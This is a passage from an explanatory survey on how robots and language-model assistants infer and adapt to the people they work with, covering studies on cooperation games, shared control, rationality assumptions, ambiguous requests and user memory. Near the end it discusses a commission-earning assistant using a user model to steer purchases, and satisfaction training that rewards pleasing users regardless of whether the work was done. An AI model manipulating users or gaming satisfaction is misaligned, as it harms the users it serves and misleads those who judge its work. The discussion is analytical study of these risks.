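The chatbot couldn't have learned about anyone from one game to the next. It opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games under every condition, and it rarely defected first. Without messages, cooperation therefore probably rose because people learned that this kind of partner was safe to cooperate with. With one short chat, people cooperated at a high rate from the first game.

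Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies participants followed when they could chat before every round. When playing with another person, about 40% used tit-for-tat and 15% always cooperated. When playing with the chatbot, about 40% always cooperated and none used tit-for-tat. These estimates are uncertain because players who rarely see a defection rarely show how they would respond to one. Still, an agent that learned to model people from games between people might expect more retaliation than it would face.

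Promises also predicted participants' behavior better than threats did. Participants almost always kept promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats when the other player defected. The study didn't vary how the chatbot made its decisions, so it doesn't compare inference with worst-case design.

### Adapting to people who make mistakes

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested a robot whose human partner had incomplete and sometimes wrong information. The person steered the robot across a simulated frozen lake with holes, slippery patches and fog. The robot's information was also unreliable. It could carry out an order, block it or take a different step, with or without an explanation.

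The robot used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the person was to accept its interventions. Before acting, it simulated how they might respond. It therefore did not assume that people would always accept its help, an assumption that can make good advice harmful.

In a first study, the robot followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. The analysis covered 29 people, who each played two rounds with each of five intervention styles. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people's least favorite style was the robot taking control without an explanation. They preferred a robot that blocked their move and explained why, although explanations didn't significantly improve scores.

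The second study compared the adaptive robot with one that followed the fixed rule and one that used the same kind of inference to hinder the person. The analysis covered 25 new people, who played two rounds with each robot. The adaptive robot scored highest, and 68% of participants liked it best. This shows that adaptation can help within a round, but scores didn't differ significantly between rounds, so the study gives no evidence of improvement over repeated rounds. Natarajan and colleagues say longer collaborations still need testing.

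Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, consider a different limitation, the number of steps people reason through about their partner. The simplest simulated person acts as if the robot weren't there. Each of the others expects a robot that responds to a simpler person. The robot predicts how the system would move with each type of person, compares these predictions with the actual movement, and gives more weight to the types that fit. It then chooses one action that takes all the types into account, instead of assuming the most likely type is correct.

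In the main test, a simulated person and the robot tried to stabilise a moving system for 30 seconds. The robot updated its estimate every 0.06 seconds, or about 500 times. Its total cost was 40.1% lower than that of a robot that responded to the most likely type, and 27.5% lower than that of a robot that averaged its stored responses to all the types. These figures come from a single starting position.

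Part of the saving came from leaving more work to the person. The simulated person's effort was 67.6, compared with 64.9 and 62.5 with the other two robots, while the robot's effort was 25.8, compared with 182.0 and 122.0 for the others. The extra work for the person might be undesirable if the robot is there because the person is weak or tired. The method can give less weight to old evidence, but this test gave all evidence full weight. The simulated people also came from the robot's list of types, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues say the method can't identify behaviour outside that list.

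A model that works in simulation can fail with real people, even over many rounds. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) paired people with AI partners to rescue victims from a burning building. The analysis covered 194 people, who each made 90 choices between two rooms. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams averaged 0.64 with a partner that modelled how the person was learning and 0.65 with one that ignored the person's choices. An ideal partner reached 0.86.

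The original model never predicted more than 65% of people's choices correctly. When the researchers later fitted it to each individual, it reached 80% after about 15 choices. In simulations with the recorded choices, the fitted model improved scores when the two rescuers needed to go to different rooms. These simulations could not show how people would have reacted to the improved partner, and an agent meeting someone new wouldn't yet have the choices used for the fitting.

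### False alarms and late switches

An agent that switches to a safe strategy also needs a rule for when to switch, and the rule can make it switch unnecessarily or too late. Suppose a robot is helping a recipe cook, who opens the cookbook on 80% of evenings. The robot goes back to washing up if the cookbook stays closed several evenings in a row. An improviser leaves the cookbook closed on 80% of evenings. The table compares two versions of the robot's rule.

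| Evenings with a closed cookbook before the robot switches | Chance of a false alarm within ten evenings | Average wait if the person becomes an improviser |
|---|---|---|
| Two in a row | 27% | 2.8 evenings |
| Three in a row | 5% | 4.8 evenings |

A false alarm loses 4 points for every evening the robot washes up instead of helping, and a late switch loses 6 points per evening. A stricter rule therefore suits people whose habits are stable, while a looser one suits people who often change. The robot may have to learn which kind of person it is working with, and it can misjudge this as well.

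AlegAATr depends on its designers to list the right assumptions and write reliable tests for them, and checking more often doesn't make up for mistakes in either. To allow for such errors, Pedersen and Crandall made a version that usually judges a recently used behaviour by what that behaviour has earned, and relies more on predictions for behaviours it hasn't tried for a while. This helps correct wrong predictions, but the agent has to use some rounds to try behaviours that may turn out badly.

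## Language-model assistants and the people they work with

Most of the agents described so far had to judge people by their movements or choices. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to hold a conversation, so an assistant built on one can also use what people tell it. But people leave things out and sometimes ask for the wrong thing.

For example, a user might ask an assistant to delete last year's reports from a shared folder that holds both drafts and final versions. An assistant that relies on inference interprets the request using the user's goals and history. If the user is preparing for an audit, they probably want to keep the final versions. A cautious assistant could ask which files they mean, or move everything to a bin from which the user can restore it. It could also delete only the drafts, which the user wants gone whether or not they meant to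 include the final versions.

This caution only resembles a worst-case-robust strategy, because the assistant has no defined set of possible partners and no calculated minimum result. It considers the readings that seem plausible, and judging plausibility requires some inference about the user. The precautions can also fail. The bin protects the user only if they notice the mistake before the bin empties, and a user who answers the question carelessly may confirm the wrong deletion.

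Questions also take up the user's time. Suppose each question counts as 1 point of burden on the user and each wrong guess counts as 5. In a single session, the assistant should ask if it has more than a 20% chance of guessing wrong. Over 20 sessions, asking every time adds up to 20 points. Asking only in the first session and then relying on memory averages 5.75 points, if the user's preference has a 5% chance of changing before each later session and the user corrects every wrong guess. If the preference changes more often than one session in five, asking every time is better.

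### How rational models expect people to be

An assistant that infers what someone wants needs an accurate idea of how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with real choices in 9,831 such problems.

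When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational rule of taking the option that pays more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. Stronger models came much closer to the rational rule but only a little closer to people. From the small Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o, the correlation with the rule rose from 0.57 to 0.94, while the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.46 to 0.61. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

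An assistant that makes this assumption in effect sets β too high, so it treats a slip as strong evidence of a preference. Its users may not notice, because people make the same assumption about each other. In a second experiment, the models ranked 47 choices between sets of candies by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. An assistant can therefore misread someone's behaviour in the same way another person would.

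Liu and colleagues used models from 2024. In a later study, *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five models on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would all pick 0. But in one earlier experiment with groups of 18, first-year students averaged 29, so a player needed to pick about 19 to win. The models played 16 versions of the game against opponents who were described to them. They picked higher numbers against less experienced players, but most still picked lower numbers than people do.

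The published version of the study included Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they expected people to be more logical than they were. But the prompt in the earlier version told the models that they had the same skills and knowledge as the other players, so a low number could also mean that a model played that role badly. The players in the game are also opponents rather than partners.

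Evidence on newer models is mostly about the choices they make themselves. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a premium one. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as something like a treat. The theory of human choice behind the study explains this effect as a shift of attention from price to quality. The researchers could measure attention to price and quality in ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of those models and prompts showed both less attention to price and more to quality. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

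These two studies suggest that an assistant should not use its own choice to predict the user's. They don't show whether newer models still mispredict people.

Models also misjudge what people find difficult, and an assistant that overestimates its user's skill may leave out a step they need. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with each other about which questions were hard, but not with the students who had to answer them. The models could not set aside their own knowledge to imitate a struggling student. Some of the missing information may already be inside the models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that human difficulty ratings could be read from a model's internal activity, although models estimate difficulty poorly when asked.

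### Unclear instructions

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) compared how well models and people work out what someone means. A simulated person walks through a grid of locked doors towards a gem and asks a helper for keys. In one scenario, the person stops beside a red door and asks for a red key "for this door". A second red door stands between them and the gem, so they need two red keys.

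Twelve of the study's 20 scenarios had incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Fifty-two students each played the helper in ten scenarios. The models received either about the same information as the students, including two worked examples, or a different prompt with seven worked examples and some extra rules.

| Helper | Identified the right gem | Gave the whole plan in the right order |
|---|---|---|
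| People | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, same information as people | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, same information as people | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven examples | 80% | 70% |

With the longer list of examples, both models did about as well as people. The difference between 80% and 85% is a single scenario. When the models had the same information as people, they did clearly worse, though the people saw animated pictures of the grid and the models saw it as text. One of the extra rules told the models to infer the desired gem from the person's movements, so part of the gain may have come from a reminder to infer at all.

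Saad and colleagues left out instructions that contain false information, so their study tests whether a model can fill a gap in a request, but not whether it can recognise a mistaken request. Because the helpers also had to act without asking questions, the study does not show how often asking would have been better.

### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant may need a user's history to interpret an unclear request. For example, if a programmer asks for a tool that collects data from websites, only past sessions may show which software library they prefer. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a programming agent with a second agent that models the user. The second agent stores past sessions, summarizes each one, and combines the summaries into a profile of the user's habits and preferences. The programming agent can consult the second agent before acting.

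The researchers built 15 user profiles from 453 real programming sessions and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions. A language model played these users and gave the agents vague versions of 500 programming tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the main model, the agent with the user model solved 59.7% of the tasks, and the standard agent solved 18.1%. On a separate test without past sessions, the figures were 63.4% and 51.9%.

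Another agent, which could search the same past sessions but had no separate user model, did worse than the agent that had one. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching the history lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%.

The researchers told all the agents to ask when they were uncertain, so this is one of the closer comparisons between inferring and asking. But some of the simulated users answered only one question at a time, or refused to answer if the agent asked too many. The standard agent also had no special training in asking good questions and wasn't designed to favour reversible actions. A better-designed cautious assistant might have lost by less.

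In a field study, 17 professional developers used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after changes. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether the developers got more done. The suggestions were much less successful when the request was extremely vague.

Zhou and colleagues gave every simulated user the same amount of history, so their results don't show how the benefit grows with more history. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 simulated users through 20 sessions on each of five kinds of problem. Each user had three preferences about how the assistant should work with them, such as wanting a short summary at the end. When the assistant ignored a preference, the user stopped making progress and corrected the assistant. After each session, the assistant wrote notes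 on what it had learned about the user and kept them for the next session.

With Llama-3.3-70B, memory raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4% and cut the number of corrections per session from 2.98 to 1.96. The reductions in corrections and conversation length grew fastest over the first five sessions and levelled off gradually towards the last ten. The gain in problems solved also tended to grow, but much less steadily. The small Qwen-2.5-7B solved slightly fewer problems with memory until the researchers trained the model to write better notes.

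In another test, 19 people each used the assistant for three sessions with memory and three without. The table shows the median number of turns per conversation.

| Tasks and assistant | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Programming, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed tasks, without memory | 8 | 8 |

In the mixed tasks, the assistant with memory was already ahead in the first session, when it had nothing to remember, so that part of its lead must have a cause other than memory, such as chance. The programming sessions give clearer evidence that memory helped, though only over three sessions and with preferences the researchers asked people to adopt.

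Mehri and colleagues point out that repeated questions become tedious over many sessions, which is the main argument for giving an assistant memory instead of having it keep asking. However, they compared assistants with and without memory, and did not test one designed to be cautious. Their simulated users also never changed their preferences and always spoke up when the assistant ignored one, whereas real users may put up with it.

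Old preferences can mislead an assistant when the user's goal changes. In one example from *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2025), a shopping assistant had learned that its user cared about performance. When the user later wanted a computer desk that looked tidy, the assistant still recommended storage drives.

An assistant can limit such errors by letting the user correct its notes. Kim, Islam and Goel describe one such assistant, SAMI, in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers. SAMI introduces students on an online course to others with similar interests. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as their current location. When the student objects, SAMI traces the step that caused the error, changes the record and explains what it did. SAMI has served over 11,000 people, and they often asked for such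 changes. But users can correct only the errors they notice, and a student who gets poor introductions may never learn that SAMI has the wrong city.

### Steering people and reading too much into them

The main objection to detailed user models is that an assistant can use them against the user. Alon's work on games with partly conflicting interests shows how this can happen. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarises a model in which a buyer knows that a seller is trying to work out what the buyer wants, so the buyer pretends to be interested in the item they like less. A seller who expects this trick stops learning anything from the buyer's behaviour.

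An agent that can predict how someone will interpret an action can use that skill to make its intentions clear or to mislead. Which it does depends on whose interests it serves. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a payoff, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the person. A shopping assistant that earns a commission does not share its user's payoff. If its records show that a user spends more when a purchase feels like a reward, it can present every purchase that way without lying.

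A cautious assistant that doesn't model its user can't tailor its pressure like this, but it can still use methods that work on most people. Removing the user model therefore reduces the danger but doesn't fix an assistant that has the wrong goal.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an assistant has done its work. In the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues, simulated users were highly satisfied despite a failed task at a rate of 21.5% with the user model and 8.8% without it. The researchers examined 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding clear communication and visible progress, and that the agent had not misled them. But training an assistant to maximise satisfaction would reward it for pleasing people whether or not it had done the work.

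An assistant can also infer intentions that aren't there. Alon reports that agents which reason through more steps about others are better at seeing through a bluff, but also more likely to find intent in random or harmless behaviour. Language models can make a simpler version of this error. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who just wanted more money would choose the same way, so these choices don't show a liking for Tenits. The models still tended to favour Tenits when they later chose for themselves. Both models are now old, but an assistant with this fault might record a lasting preference for an airline when someone had only picked the cheaper flight.

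Alon's remedy is an agent that infers what the other player is doing but, much like AlegAATr, switches to a policy prepared in advance when its predictions fail. When one side's gain is the other's loss, that policy is maximin. In games with mixed interests, it is a grim trigger, which punishes the other player forever. In simulations, switching policies this way protected the agent from players who reasoned further ahead than it could. Permanent punishment would be a terrible response to a user's slip, so an assistant would need a milder fallback, such as going back to asking questions. Alon does not test one.

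Defenders of inference reply that an assistant also needs inference to notice when help is unwanted. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) concerns assistants that can offer help before anyone asks. Such an assistant has to decide whether to act or stay silent, and people differ in what they find helpful. The paper's assistant first learns from simulated users what people's preferences tend to have in common, then adapts to its own user based on their reactions. Asking users whether they want help does not avoid the problem, because the question also interrupts them, and always staying silent leaves them without help when they want it.

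This reply justifies some inference, but not an unlimited record of someone's weaknesses. An assistant might need to know only that a user ignores suggestions in the morning. Useful information is hard to separate from information about weaknesses, however, because the signs that someone is tired enough to want help may also show that they are easy to persuade. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that developers get users' consent, tell them what the assistant stores and how it uses it, keep as little as possible, and let users delete it. Their design also allows the user model to stay on the user's device while the programming agent runs elsewhere. This limits who can see the profile, but doesn't restrict how the assistant uses the user model's advice.
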